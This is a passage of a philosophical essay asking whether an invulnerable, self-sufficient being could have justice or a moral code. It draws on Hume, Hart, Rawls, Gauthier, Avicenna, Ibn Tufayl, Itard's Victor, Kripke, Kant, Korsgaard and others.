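Hume recognised that people could abuse this reasoning. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over native Americans had "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing", and that Europeans had then thrown off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. He also wrote that men in many nations were strong enough to keep women in something like slavery, but that women could commonly win a share of rights through social skill and charm. Force is therefore not the only power that matters, and a being that nobody could hurt might still be open to charm.

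Losing the protection of justice may matter less than it seems. Sugden (2019), in *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection*, argues that for Hume, duties of humanity can be just as binding as duties of justice. A father's duty to look after his children, for example, is as strict as a debtor's duty to pay. The two kinds of duty differ in what causes the feelings behind them. People first follow rules about property and promises out of self-interest, and only later disapprove of violations because they sympathize with the victims. Onlookers could therefore condemn the being for robbing the farmer even if they could do nothing about it. But the being would condemn itself only if it also felt some sympathy, and without sympathy, Hume's duty of gentle treatment would not motivate it either.

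### Hart's land crabs

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined that people had become invulnerable to attack by one another. They might have impenetrable shells, like giant land crabs, and extract their food from the air by an internal chemical process. Hart argued that rules forbidding the free use of violence would then lose the "necessary nonarbitrary status" they have for us, as would rules establishing a minimum of property, enough for people to grow food and keep it until they eat it. As things are, he thought, a legal system without such rules would have no point in having any others.

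Hart did not claim that the armoured people would have no law or morality. They could keep a rule against hitting one another, but it would be optional, much as a dress code is for us. He also thought that any system of general rules includes one element of justice, treating like cases alike, and this does not depend on having soft bodies. If the armoured people had a rule that whoever arrives first at a concert gets the best seat, an usher who ignored it for his friends would be acting unjustly.

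The shells and the food from the air each make different rules unnecessary. People who had shells but still farmed would need a rule against theft, because a thief could starve them without touching them. Even people with both advantages could presumably lie to one another or lock somebody out of the concert. Our being is more secure, because even lies and exclusion cannot harm it.

It also matters whether the being is the only one that cannot be harmed. A rule against violence would protect nobody if everyone were invulnerable, but if only the being is, everyone else still needs the rule and the being can still break it. Hart's argument gives no reason to think the rule would then lose its point, though the being would have no interest of its own in having it. Hart made a related point about legal systems that protect slave owners but leave slaves open to violence and theft. He thought the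 slaves would have "every moral reason to revolt", and he did not think their lack of power deprived them of a moral claim.

### When is justice needed?

In *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first published 1971), John Rawls used the term "circumstances of justice" for the conditions that give justice a point, and credited Hume with the best account of them. In brief, they hold when people make conflicting claims on the division of social advantages under moderate scarcity. Rawls's fuller list adds that people are vulnerable to attack and similar enough in their powers that nobody can dominate the rest. Without such circumstances there would be no occasion for justice, just as there would be no occasion for physical courage if there were no threat of injury or death.

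The armoured concert-goers meet the brief version because they all want the best seat and only one can have it. Nobody can attack them, so they do not meet the fuller list, but they still seem to need a fair way to decide who gets the seat. So invulnerability more clearly removes the need for justice as protection than the need for justice as a way of sharing things.

Making the being perfectly good might not remove the need for justice either. Rawls thought that saints who shared one ideal would have no disputes about justice, but that saints with different ideals could oppose each other as bitterly as anyone else. Estlund (2016), in *What Is Circumstantial About Justice?*, argues that justice might still apply among morally flawless people.

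In *The circumstances of justice*, Peter Vanderschraaf (2006) argues that the standard conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for justice. For example, they can all hold in a prisoner's dilemma, where nobody has any justice to rely on. He instead proposes a test from game theory. The parties must have several possible stable arrangements, in which anyone who departed alone would do worse. They must also settle on one in which nobody gets their best possible result, and all know that they are doing so. On his account, justice requires everyone to give something up.

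A being that is both invulnerable and self-sufficient fails this test. What it gets depends only on what it does, so its only stable choice is to do what suits it best, which means giving nothing up. An invulnerable being that still wants help could pass, because it might lose that help by departing from the arrangement.

### Bargaining over twelve sacks

In David Gauthier's theory, constrained maximisers keep their agreements only if these are reasonably fair, so he needed an account of a fair bargain. The parties start from what each would have without an agreement, and whatever more they can produce together is the cooperative surplus. Gauthier argued that rational bargainers would make equal concessions relative to what each could hope to gain. When they are dividing a single good, they would split the surplus equally.

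Suppose the being and a farmer can produce 12 sacks of grain by working together. Without an agreement, the being takes whatever the farmer grows and leaves him nothing. If the farmer cannot hurt it, the being gets 10 sacks this way. An agreement therefore adds 2 sacks, which they split equally, so the being ends up with 11 and the farmer with 1. Now suppose the farmer can fight back, and the being's injuries would reduce its gain without an agreement to the equivalent of 6 sacks. An agreement then adds 6, so the being ends up with 9 and the farmer with 3. If the being can get all 12 sacks by itself, there is nothing to bargain over.

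| The being's situation | Gets without agreement | Surplus | The being's total | The farmer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invulnerable and needs no help | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Invulnerable but gains from help | 10 | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| The farmer can hurt it | 6 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| It gets nothing without the farmer | 0 | 12 | 6 | 6 |

In general, if the being would get *d* sacks without an agreement, it gets 6 + *d*/2 with one, and the farmer gets 6 − *d*/2. For every sack he could make it lose by fighting, he gets half a sack more, even though they never fight. He would get three sacks if he could hurt the being. Its invulnerability reduces his share to one sack, and its self-sufficiency reduces it to zero. Gauthier accepted that some parties would be left with nothing. In a passage that Sugden quotes, he wrote that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities "fall beyond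 the pale of a morality tied to mutuality".

But Gauthier would not have accepted the being's starting position. He held that people may not begin bargaining with gains they made by leaving others worse off than if they had never met. Suppose the farmer would have grown 4 sacks in peace, and the being would have gathered 2 elsewhere. The surplus is then 6, and splitting it equally gives the being 5 sacks in total and the farmer 7. Most people would find this much fairer. Gauthier imposed this restriction because he thought victims would not willingly keep an agreement that began from a robbery.

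Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, quotes Vanderschraaf's objection that Gauthier assumes property rights that the agreement was supposed to establish. The objection is particularly strong here because a being that can take 10 sacks has no selfish reason to accept 5. If it refuses, it may lose the farmer's willing help, but that help could never be worth more than 2 sacks to it.

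Rawls rejected this approach, arguing that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. He criticised R. B. Braithwaite's example of a pianist, Luke, and a trumpeter, Matthew, who disturb each other's playing. Matthew would rather they both played at once than not at all, while Luke prefers silence. This gives Matthew an advantage, and Braithwaite's calculation awards him 26 evenings of play to Luke's 17. Rawls supposes instead that Matthew is a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays. By the same reasoning, Matthew may then drum whenever he likes. An invulnerable being would be in the drummer's position in every dispute, because nothing the other side did could bother it.

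Rawls's solution was to ask what principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own strength, talents or place in society. If the being did not know whether it was the invulnerable one or the farmer, it would have good reason to protect the farmer. But it does know, and Rawls's procedure cannot motivate it unless it is already willing to set that knowledge aside. Hare's argument has a similar difficulty, because it requires an invulnerable being to take seriously the thought of being fragile.

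### Do the powerless have a claim?

Brian Barry argued in *Theories of Justice* (1989) that people usually think justice matters most where power is very unequal. A theory in which justice stops applying in those cases therefore seems to be about something other than justice. Barry preferred to see justice as impartiality, where rules are just if nobody, whatever their bargaining power, could reasonably reject them as a basis for agreement. The farmer could reasonably reject a rule that let the being take his grain. Rousseau took a similar view two centuries earlier, writing that the social contract replaces natural physical inequality with "a moral and legitimate equality" (quoted in Heath, *On the Scope of Egalitarian Justice*, 2006).

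Martha Nussbaum made a related criticism in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). She argued that social contract theories confuse who designs the principles of justice with whom the principles are for. A person with a severe mental disability may be unable to bargain over the principles and still be entitled to their protection. Nussbaum based such claims on dignity and extended them to animals. She also thought that people cooperate out of compassion and a love of justice as well as for their own advantage.

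Hope (2010) defends Hume against both critics, arguing that Hume's account of the circumstances of justice does not assume that justice is mutual advantage. This may answer the general charge, but Hume's remarks about the weaker creatures are still hard to reconcile with Barry's view.

Barry and Nussbaum give good reasons to think that the being would respect the farmer's claim if it had a proper sense of justice, but they do not show that it would have one. Barry's impartial person wants to be able to justify herself to others, and a being without that wish could understand his theory and ignore it.

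Defenders of justice as mutual advantage have tried to show that the theory can include the powerless. *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (Vanderschraaf 2011) discusses the objection that the theory would deny all the benefits of justice to the most vulnerable, meaning people who cannot contribute much to others or threaten them. In a later book, *Strategic Justice*, Vanderschraaf answers with a model in which people meet in pairs over many rounds. In each round, a provider produces something and decides how much to share with a recipient. An active recipient can reject the offer, which destroys the good for both of them. An inactive recipient, who might be ill, can only take what the provider gives. Under Vanderschraaf's rule, providers give half to anyone who has always followed the rule, active or inactive. A provider who breaks it gets nothing as a recipient for the rest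 of the game, and active recipients reject anything he offers.

Everyone in the model is inactive some of the time, so people do better under this rule than if providers shared only with active recipients. The rule can benefit even a provider who meets only inactive recipients, as long as he is inactive himself more than about 29 per cent of the time.

Eriksson objects that healthy people would do better still if they shared with everyone except those who are permanently inactive, who are usually easy to identify. The same amount would then be divided among fewer people. She rejects the reply that severely disabled people contribute in other ways, such as by giving love and care, on the grounds that nobody's access to food should depend on making a provider feel loved. She also thinks Vanderschraaf brings in a moral assumption when he requires contributions only from those who can make them,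 which is much the same fault he found in Gauthier. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes the charge that such a theory cannot protect the vulnerable from the charge that it does not guarantee their protection. A model like Vanderschraaf's is enough to answer the first charge.

But the model does not help the farmer. Everyone an invulnerable being meets is an inactive recipient, because nobody can make it worse off by rejecting an offer. The being is never inactive itself, so it falls far short of 29 per cent. It also never plays a second round, so nobody could punish it for keeping everything. And it lacks the selfish reason human beings have to look after the sick, which is that they may be sick themselves tomorrow.

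Sugden suggests that people might come to include the powerless in another way. In some British working-class communities before the welfare state, workers took up a collection for any colleague who was sick. It is a small step from a rule that everyone who is well should contribute to a rule that everyone who is well should contribute if they can, which covers people who could never contribute. Sugden thinks humanity, rather than mutual advantage, would explain this step. The being has never belonged to such a scheme, so it has no rule of its own to extend, but it could learn the extended rule from people who already follow it.

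### Which virtues would gods need?

Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that most virtues would be ridiculous in a god. It would be absurd to imagine gods making contracts and returning deposits. They face no dangers, so they cannot be brave, and they have nobody to be generous to. It would be tasteless to praise them for controlling bad appetites that they do not have. He concluded that the activity of the gods must be contemplation. Epicurus likewise thought that a blissful and immortal being would feel neither anger nor gratitude, because both come from weakness. (Later theologians had to explain how a god without needs could nevertheless be just.)

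Our being is less secure than Aristotle's gods, because it is invulnerable only to other agents. It might need courage in a thunderstorm, and it might be greedy enough to need self-control. If it could gain from other people's help, it could have reason to be grateful. But it would have no occasion to stand up to an enemy, and it couldn't forgive anyone for harming it, though perhaps it could forgive a lie that did it no harm.

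Other virtues depend on other people's needs, so the being could have them without needing anything itself. It could be kind to a lost child, or honest with a traveller who asks which path is safe. It could even be a good judge between two farmers who both claim a field, since neither could bribe or threaten it.

Aristotle's gods seem ridiculous returning deposits because he pictures them dealing only with one another. The example is less absurd when the depositor is human. Suppose a traveller leaves her coat with the being while she swims in a river, and it says it will wait. The being never feels the cold, so it has no use for the coat, and she could do nothing if it took the coat and left. But she will freeze without it. If the being waits and returns the coat because it said it would, Hume would have to call this humanity, while Barry could call it justice.

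## Could a person created or raised alone tell right from wrong?

The traveller who left her coat with the being probably learned as a child that people should do what they say they will, but the being had no childhood. Muslim theologians and philosophers argued a thousand years ago about whether someone without an upbringing could know that lying is wrong.

The Mu'tazilites, a school of theologians that began in Iraq in the eighth century, held that people can recognise some acts as bad by reason, without scripture or custom. *Towards New Perspectives on Ethics in Islam* (Bouhafa, 2021) explains that they considered only pointless lying self-evidently bad, and inferred that lying is bad in general. Ayman Shihadeh, writing in Bouhafa's collection, adds that they thought an act's badness depended on its circumstances. For example, harming someone is wrong if he doesn't deserve it, it prevents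 no greater harm and it serves no sound purpose. They regarded this wrongness as a real feature of the act, which any sane adult could recognise. One of their arguments was that a person who could get the same coin by lying or by telling the truth would tell the truth.

Their rivals, the Ash'arites, replied that people who call an act bad in ordinary speech are only expressing their dislike of it. The Ash'arites held that God's commands were the only authoritative standard.

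### Avicenna's newcomer

The Persian philosopher Avicenna (980–1037) classed moral maxims as "widely accepted", meaning that nothing supports them except the fact that people accept them. His test, which Sebti (2021) quotes from three of his works in *Le mal moral chez Avicenne*, was to imagine coming into existence all at once with a fully developed intellect but no upbringing and no emotions. Avicenna thought you could then suspend judgement about whether it is bad to lie or to take another man's property, but not about whether a whole is greater than its part.

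In another version, the newcomer is an adult who has never heard an opinion, belonged to a nation or lived under a government, but who has looked at the world and remembers what he saw. He takes a belief and tries to doubt it. In the remaining version, he must also disregard shame, the common interest and anything he has generalised from experience. He finds that he can doubt both that justice is good and that people ought to thank those who help them.

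This newcomer differs from Avicenna's more famous "flying man", who comes into existence floating in the air, with nothing to see or touch, and still knows that he exists. Avicenna used him to argue that the soul is distinct from the body. Sebti points out that the two arguments have a similar structure. But the newcomer has experience of the world, and his argument concerns what he would believe about right and wrong.

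The newcomer finds that he can doubt that lying is bad, but he doesn't conclude that it is acceptable. Avicenna wrote that some of the maxims are true but need proof, and that others are true only under a condition that most people overlook. Sebti nevertheless concludes that, for Avicenna, human reason can't discover moral norms by itself and people have to receive them from a prophet. Avicenna's political argument gives this reading some support. He argues that people can't live without exchanging goods and services, and that exchange requires law. But if they had only their own opinions to go by, each would think that what others owed him was just and that what he owed them was unjust, so they need a lawgiver. This argument shows that people would disagree, perhaps because they are biased, but not that nobody could work out the answer. Bouhafa thinks that Avicenna denied that the maxims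 are self-evident but not that they can count as knowledge, which fits better with Avicenna's remarks about proof. On this reading, the newcomer could become convinced that lying is wrong, but only through an argument.

Avicenna's test also removes feeling, as well as upbringing. He thought that pity, shame and a sense of honour were part of human nature, and that most people had an instinctive tenderness that made the slaughter of animals seem ugly to them. The newcomer has to set these feelings aside. But somebody who really came into existence fully grown, as Swampman did, would have them and might dislike cruelty from the first day. The test is therefore about what intellect finds self-evident without feeling, not about what a newly created human being would think.

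Passing the test also would not show that a belief was true. Avicenna held that people and animals have a faculty called estimation, by which a sheep senses that a wolf is dangerous. In people, it also produces a strong conviction that everything that exists must be in some place, which Avicenna thought false. The newcomer would find this as hard to doubt as the truths of logic. Black (1993), in *Estimation (Wahm) in Avicenna*, observes that if natural convictions differ so much in reliability, we cannot judge whether to trust a belief by whether it comes naturally. So even if the Mu'tazilites were right that nobody could doubt the badness of pointless lying, that alone would not show that it was bad.

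### Al-Ghazali on where the maxims come from

The successful introduction of Avicenna's ideas into Muslim theology began with al-Ghazali (1058–1111), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *al-Ghazali*. As an Ash'arite, he used Avicenna's account of moral maxims against the Mu'tazilites. Harvey's *Primordial Human Nature (fiṭra)* reports Frank Griffel's conclusion that al-Ghazali recognised a set of judgements that all people share, regardless of how they live or what they have learned. The set excludes widely accepted maxims, because those depend on education.

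Al-Ghazali still had to explain why the maxims seem self-evident, and according to Shihadeh, he blamed three errors. First, people call an act bad because it frustrates their own aims, then mistake the badness for a property of the act. Second, they treat what is usually true as if it were always true. Adults teach children that lying is bad without mentioning exceptions, such as lying to save a virtuous person's life, because they don't want the children to take lying lightly. Third, people transfer their feelings from one thing to another by association, as when a man who has been bitten by a snake recoils from a patterned rope.

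Only the lesson about lying requires a teacher. Someone who grew up alone could still make the other mistakes and might, for example, come to believe that thorn bushes are wicked.

Al-Ghazali explained the duty to rescue in a similar way. A man who finds a stranger dying feels painful pity. He imagines himself dying while others refuse to help, and condemns them for it. Then he imagines the stranger condemning him, and he helps in order to stop his own distress. If the sense of duty arises this way, it would be hard for a person who had never met anyone to imagine being refused help, or for an invulnerable being to imagine needing it.

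Some of al-Ghazali's criticism is unfair to the Mu'tazilites. He argued that harming someone can't be bad in itself because it is sometimes good, but Shihadeh calls this a straw man, since the Mu'tazilites had already said that whether harm is bad depends on the circumstances. The lie that saves a life also isn't a counterexample to a maxim about pointless lies. His psychological explanation is a more serious challenge, because it shows how a maxim could seem self-evident without being so. But it doesn't show that the maxims are false, since children also learn true things from adults, such as that the earth goes round the sun.

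### Hayy's duties to plants

In the twelfth century, the Andalusian philosopher Ibn Tufayl wrote *Hayy ibn Yaqzan*, a story about a man alone on an island. Hayy reasons from the natural world to the existence of God, as Avicenna thought a person could, and also concludes that he has duties. Ibn Tufayl gives two accounts of how Hayy got there. In one, his mother, a princess, puts him in a chest and the sea carries him to the island. In the other, he forms from fermenting clay, so he has no ancestors. The rest of his life is the same in both, which suggests that Ibn Tufayl didn't think ancestry affected what a person could come to know.

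A gazelle feeds Hayy and looks after him. When she dies, he cuts her open to find what has gone wrong, and decides that whatever he loved in her has left the body. He learns to bury her by watching a raven bury another raven. Over the following decades, he studies plants, animals and the sky, and concludes that everything depends on a single perfect maker.

Hayy works out how to treat other living things only after this. If one plant is shading another, he moves whatever is in the way. He waters plants that are drying out, frees animals from thorns and predators, and clears blocked streams. Eating is a problem because it prevents other creatures from completing their lives, but he thinks letting himself starve would be worse. So he eats ripe fruit and puts the seeds where they can grow. If there isn't enough fruit, he may eat eggs or meat, but only from the most plentiful kinds, and he never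 wipes out a species.

His reasoning depends on three premises. First, the maker intends each kind of thing to reach a certain end, as a fruit is supposed to ripen and leave seeds. Second, the stars know the maker and benefit everything below them by giving light and warmth. Third, Hayy can also know the maker, and his own happiness depends on becoming more like the stars. The first premise explains why it is bad to eat an unripe fruit, but without the third, Hayy could know what a plant needs and still not help it. A person could doubt all three premises, and Hayy reaches his duties by a long argument rather than finding them self-evident, so his success isn't a counterexample to Avicenna's test.

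The last premise also makes the duties less secure than they seem. Hayy later decides that looking after plants and animals keeps his mind on physical things and distracts him from contemplating the maker, so he stops. If he had helped them mainly for their sake, their needs would still have given him a reason to continue.

The duties Hayy discovers include little of what Hume called justice. Eventually a hermit named Absal comes to the island, teaches Hayy to speak and tells him about the religion of Absal's people. Hayy agrees with most of it, but he can't see why it needs rules about trade, taxes and theft. He thinks people who understood the truth wouldn't care about property. He changes his mind after he visits Absal's people and fails to teach them.

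Hayy's story shows how someone who had never met another person could come to hold himself to standards about the good of other creatures. That would be enough for Foot's content test, as long as he cared about that good. But Hayy is not much like the being in our question, because he could starve and he spent years with a gazelle that loved him.

### Hume's solitary being and Smith's mirror

In his 1751 discussion of justice, Hume imagined that nature had made every human being self-sufficient and cut off from all the others. He wrote that so solitary a being would be "as much incapable of justice, as of ...". It would never practise restraint, because it would have no use for it. He added that it would prefer itself to every other being on every occasion, which seems to rule out Hayy's kindness to animals as well as justice. But Hume had stipulated that each person in this world loved only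 himself. Solitude and self-sufficiency do not imply that a person would love nobody else. Hayy, for example, loved the gazelle.

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith argued that somebody who grew up without any contact with other people could no more judge his own character than the beauty of his own face, because he would have no mirror for either. The things that pleased or hurt him would occupy his whole attention, and he would hardly ever think about his own desires. Once he joined a society, he would notice that people approved of some of his feelings and disliked others. This would please or shame him, and he would start to examine himself. Smith thought people later learn to judge themselves by imagining how an impartial spectator would see them, even when nobody is watching.

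This plausibly describes how most people learn to judge themselves, but Smith gave little reason to think there is no other way. A man alone can still see his face in a pond. Ibn Tufayl's Hayy compares himself with the animals, is distressed that he is naked and has no horns, and makes himself clothes. Memory might be enough for him to judge himself. Darwin's swallow, if she had a human mind, would be miserable about her dead chicks without any other bird to reproach her. A solitary man who had let a tame goat die because he was too lazy to fetch water could feel the same regret and decide not to be lazy again.

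Smith's argument also applies less to a being that meets thousands of strangers once each than to one that is entirely alone. The first could see disapproval in a stranger's face as well as anyone could, but it couldn't apologise the next day and find out whether apologising was the right thing to do.

### Victor and the closet

In 1800 a boy of about twelve came out of the woods in southern France. He couldn't speak, and he had apparently lived wild for several years. Jean Itard, a young doctor in Paris, named him Victor and spent about five years trying to educate him, while a housekeeper, Madame Guérin, looked after him.

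Victor stole food, and Itard cured him of it by taking away Victor's own treats in return. But Itard couldn't tell whether the boy now understood that stealing was wrong or only feared losing his treats, so he planned a test, which he described in a report of 1806. One day, when Victor had worked well for more than two hours and expected a reward, Itard suddenly pretended to be angry. He scattered the boy's books and cards around the room and dragged him towards a dark closet where he had sometimes shut him up as a punishment. Victor had always gone in quietly when he had done something wrong. This time he braced himself against the door frame, and when Itard tried to lift him, he bit Itard's hand hard. Itard was delighted and took the bite as proof that his pupil had a sense of justice and injustice.

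The comparison with earlier punishments makes it less likely that Victor was simply afraid of the closet. But Victor had learned that good work brought rewards and misbehaviour brought the closet, so he may have been reacting only to Itard breaking that pattern. A dog may also growl if its owner offers it a bone and then snatches it away. To separate a sense of injustice from disappointment, Itard would have needed to see whether Victor objected when somebody else was punished unfairly. Itard also tried the test only once, and he badly wanted it to succeed.

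Even if Itard was right, we can learn little from the test about somebody raised alone. Victor had human ancestors and therefore whatever dispositions natural selection had given them. Nobody knows how long he had lived with people before he was lost or abandoned. By the time of the test he had lived for years with people who cared for him, and Itard believed he had taught the boy this sense of justice. Nobody could repeat the test on an invulnerable being, because it would have no reason to fear being shut in a closet.

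### Can one person follow a rule?

An agent that holds itself to a standard can fail to meet it without noticing, because thinking that it is following a rule is not the same as following it. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned whether someone who has only his own opinion to go by can make this kind of mistake. If whatever seems right to him is right, Wittgenstein wrote, then we can't talk about "right" at all.

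Saul Kripke developed this into a sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and when somebody asks you for 68 plus 57, you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, you should have answered 5. Your past answers can't prove him wrong, because they fit both rules. Any instructions you gave yourself consist of words, and he can reinterpret those too. It doesn't help to say that you were always disposed to answer 125, because people are also disposed to make mistakes.

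The same argument applies to Hayy. He has a rule of helping animals in trouble, and one morning he finds an unfamiliar gazelle with a broken leg. The sceptic can suggest that his rule was always to help animals until that morning and ignore them afterwards. If Hayy walks past and feels he is being consistent, it is hard to say what makes him wrong.

On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein's solution was to look at what other people do. We say that someone means addition by "plus" if his answers generally agree with ours, and we correct him when they don't. Such judgments make no sense for one person considered in isolation. But Kripke thought we could still say that a castaway follows rules. If we watched Hayy and he behaved as we would expect of somebody with his rule, we could say that he followed it, because we would be applying our community's standards to him. Wittgenstein imagined people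 who only ever talked to themselves, and thought that an explorer might be able to translate what they said.

Simon Blackburn replied in "The Individual Strikes Back" (1984) that the community is in no better position than the individual. Everyone's past answers are still finite in number, and they fit both "plus" and "quus". If a community can still have a rule, why an individual can't is unclear. Blackburn imagined a man, alone since birth, who finds a Rubik's cube on the beach and fiddles with it until he can solve it from any position. The man seems to be following principles, and he can tell when he has made a wrong turn.

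Blackburn seems right that adding more people doesn't answer the sceptic. Other people are still useful, because they notice mistakes that a person would rather not see in himself. But a solitary person can also check himself in some ways. If Hayy decided to plant the seeds of every fruit he ate, and later found a pile of them drying on a rock where he had left them, he would have evidence that he had broken his rule while thinking he was keeping it.

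The being that meets strangers is easier to defend against Kripke's argument, because a stranger can tell it when it is breaking its own rule, if it has had time to explain the rule.

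## Could reason alone give a being moral obligations?

The ability to follow rules doesn't give a being a reason to follow one rule rather than another. Immanuel Kant thought reason alone supplies the most important rule, so every being that can reason has the same basic obligation, whatever its origin. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that a moral law must hold with absolute necessity, so "You ought not to lie" must bind all rational beings, not only humans. He concluded that moral law could not be based on human nature or human circumstances, which might have been different.

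Having an obligation differs from having a moral code, since a thief may have an obligation to respect property without ever holding himself to it. But Kant believed that even the most ordinary human reasoning contained moral concepts, and that the thought of duty could move people to act without help from feeling or self-interest.

Kant held that we should act only on principles that we could will as laws for everyone. Suppose the being offers to look after a swimmer's coat, intending to keep it. If everybody who wanted a coat did this, nobody would hand one over, so the trick would fail. The being therefore can't consistently will its principle as a universal law while relying on the swimmer's trust. This is true even though the being can't be harmed, because the contradiction is in its plan.

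Kant's argument for helping others is less convincing here. He described a prosperous man who harms nobody but sees no reason to help anyone. Kant accepted that the human race could survive if everyone were like this, but he thought the man could not will such a world, because the man might need help himself one day. That reason doesn't apply to a self-sufficient being, which will never need help. Kant also held that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. This would require the being to care about the swimmer whether or not it needed her, but Kant still has to explain why the being must see her as an end.

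Kant did think there could be a rational being to whom the word "ought" did not apply. A person who knows she should return a coat may also want to keep it, so she experiences the moral law as a command. God, or any other being with what Kant called a holy will, would have no conflicting wants and so would follow the same law without feeling any pressure. Nobody can hurt our being, but that alone does not give it a holy will. If it likes the coat, it can be tempted to keep it, and Kant would say that it ought to resist.

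Kant also doubted that anyone could point with certainty to a single act done purely from duty, because self-love might be an unnoticed motive. The being would be a slightly clearer case than any person. If it returned the coat, neither fear nor hope of a favour in return could explain why, although vanity still might.

### From acting for reasons to valuing other people

In *The Sources of Normativity*, based on her 1992 lectures, Christine Korsgaard tried to show why a rational being must value others. She starts from the fact that people can step back from their desires. A hungry dog that sees food simply eats it, but a hungry woman can ask whether her hunger gives her a reason to eat this food now. Once she asks, the strength of her hunger doesn't settle the question, so she needs a principle for deciding which desires to act on.

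The requirement to act on some law is easy to satisfy. An agent's law might be to do whatever she feels like at the moment, or whatever benefits her most over her whole life. Korsgaard therefore separates this requirement from the moral law, which says to act only on principles that all rational beings could agree to act on together. She thinks Kant's argument establishes the requirement but not yet the moral law.

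The law an agent adopts depends on what Korsgaard calls the agent's practical identity, a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living. For example, a psychiatrist keeps her patients' secrets because repeating them would mean failing as a psychiatrist. Many of these identities, such as being a friend or a member of a religion, come from lasting relationships. A being that never meets anyone twice would have fewer to choose from. It might think of itself only as the guardian of its own interests, which would make it an egoist.

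Korsgaard then asks why any of these identities should matter. She answers that a creature that reflects needs some conception of itself in order to act. A psychiatrist who gave up psychiatry would still be the kind of creature that needs reasons. So if she treats anything as a reason, Korsgaard argues, she must treat that nature as important. Kant had argued similarly that we take things to be important because they are important to us, and so must take ourselves to be important. Although Korsgaard calls this valuing one's "humanity", the argument depends on the capacity for reflection and not on human descent, so it would apply to Swampman if he can think.

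This step is open to doubt. A queen can make people knights without being a knight, so perhaps a chooser can make things valuable without being valuable. Korsgaard later reformulated the point in *Valuing Our Humanity*, arguing that when we treat what is good for us as good absolutely, and so worth pursuing, we express the value we place on ourselves. This seems true of most people, but a being that treated its projects as mere pastimes might not think they were good absolutely.

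Critics most often reject the next step: if my humanity makes my aims worth pursuing, consistency seems to require that yours does the same for your aims. But I can accept that you have reasons without accepting that they are reasons for me. Two chess players each have a reason to win, but that doesn't give either a reason to let the other win.

Korsgaard agrees that consistency alone is not enough, but she argues that reasons were never private. She draws on Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that was impossible in principle to communicate to anyone else. If you speak to me in a language I know, I can hardly hear your words as mere noise. If you call my name and I walk on, I am ignoring you, and I will probably feel that I owe you an excuse. Suppose I am tormenting you, and you ask how I would like it if someone did that to me. I realise that I would resent it and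 think my tormentor had an obligation to stop. Since I would think so simply because I am a person, I have to admit that I have the same obligation to you.

The examples describe ordinary life well, but they don't seem to prove that reason alone creates obligations. A soldier who intercepts an enemy order may understand every word of it without having any reason to obey. Korsgaard herself says in a note that other people's demands are, strictly speaking, only candidate reasons. A being could consider the swimmer's request for her coat, as it considers its own desires, and reject it.

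The question about torment also works less well on an invulnerable being, which could truthfully answer that nobody will ever torment it. Korsgaard might instead ask how it would like to be lied to or treated as a piece of furniture. This version may have more force, because people can resent contempt even when it does them no harm. But it works only if the being cares how others regard it. *An Adam Smithian Account of Humanity* (2023) turns from Korsgaard's claim about public reasons to Smith's moral philosophy for help with the same step.

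Alan Gewirth's argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978) is harder to apply to a being that can't be harmed. Gewirth thought that every agent must claim a right to freedom and well-being, because it can't pursue any aim without them, and must then recognise the same right in all other agents. A person has to make this claim because others could imprison or injure her. A being that nobody can imprison or injure doesn't need to claim this right, so it has no claim to extend to others.

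### Who cares about being an agent?

Even if acting does commit an agent to certain principles, someone could still ask why acting matters. In *Agency, shmagency*, David Enoch (2006) imagined a "shmagent", a creature that closely resembles an agent but lacks the features that philosophers such as Korsgaard consider essential to agency. If it is told that its movements don't count as actions unless it aims at a certain kind of self-government, it replies that it is happy not to perform actions. Enoch concluded that Korsgaard needs to show that we have a reason to be agents, although her theory was supposed to make that unnecessary.

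J. David Velleman defended a similar type of theory, in which agents aim to understand themselves and so tend to do what makes sense to them. He replied that anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already an agent, because they are looking for considerations to act on. Korsgaard similarly thinks that human beings have no choice about whether to act. Enoch objected that a prisoner whose guards make him play chess every day can't escape the game, but may still have no reason to try to win.

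Other defenders think Enoch's demand is unreasonable. In *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, Paakkunainen (2018) argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody had a further reason to be an agent. Similarly, a woman can have good reasons to eat and sleep even if she had no reason to be born. In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) argues that both sides are wrong about where the standards of agency get their authority, and that the objection is much weaker than it looks.

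Whatever the answer, our being is no worse off than we are, because it makes promises, plans journeys and changes its mind, which makes it an agent by any ordinary measure. The more serious question for it is whether the standards of agency include any morality. In *How We Get Along* (2009), Velleman argued that the wish to make sense of oneself and one another gradually pushes people towards moral ways of living, because they have to work out shared routines they can all understand. He did not claim that the standards of agency force every agent to be moral. The gradual process he described needs companions and time, so a being that meets each stranger only once would largely miss it.

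### The consistent Caligula

Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, whose only aim is to make others suffer as much as possible. He knows all the relevant facts, never contradicts himself and would keep the same aim however long he thought about it. Gibbard asked whether this Caligula would be making a mistake in reasoning.

Sharon Street says he would not. As a constructivist, she thinks truths about value follow from the standpoint of agents who value things. In her version, an agent has a reason to do something if the judgement that he has one would survive when he tested all his values against one another. Korsgaard, also a constructivist, thinks every agent's standpoint contains a commitment to humanity. Street thinks there is no particular value that every agent's standpoint must contain, so she has to accept that this Caligula has every reason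 to torture people.

She tries to make the conclusion less shocking by stressing how strange Gibbard's figure is. A real tyrant also wants admiration, enjoys company and loves a few people, so honest reflection might well turn him against cruelty. We have to remove all of that to make Gibbard's figure coherent, and he then resembles a visitor from another planet more than a man. We would also have excellent reasons of our own to stop him.

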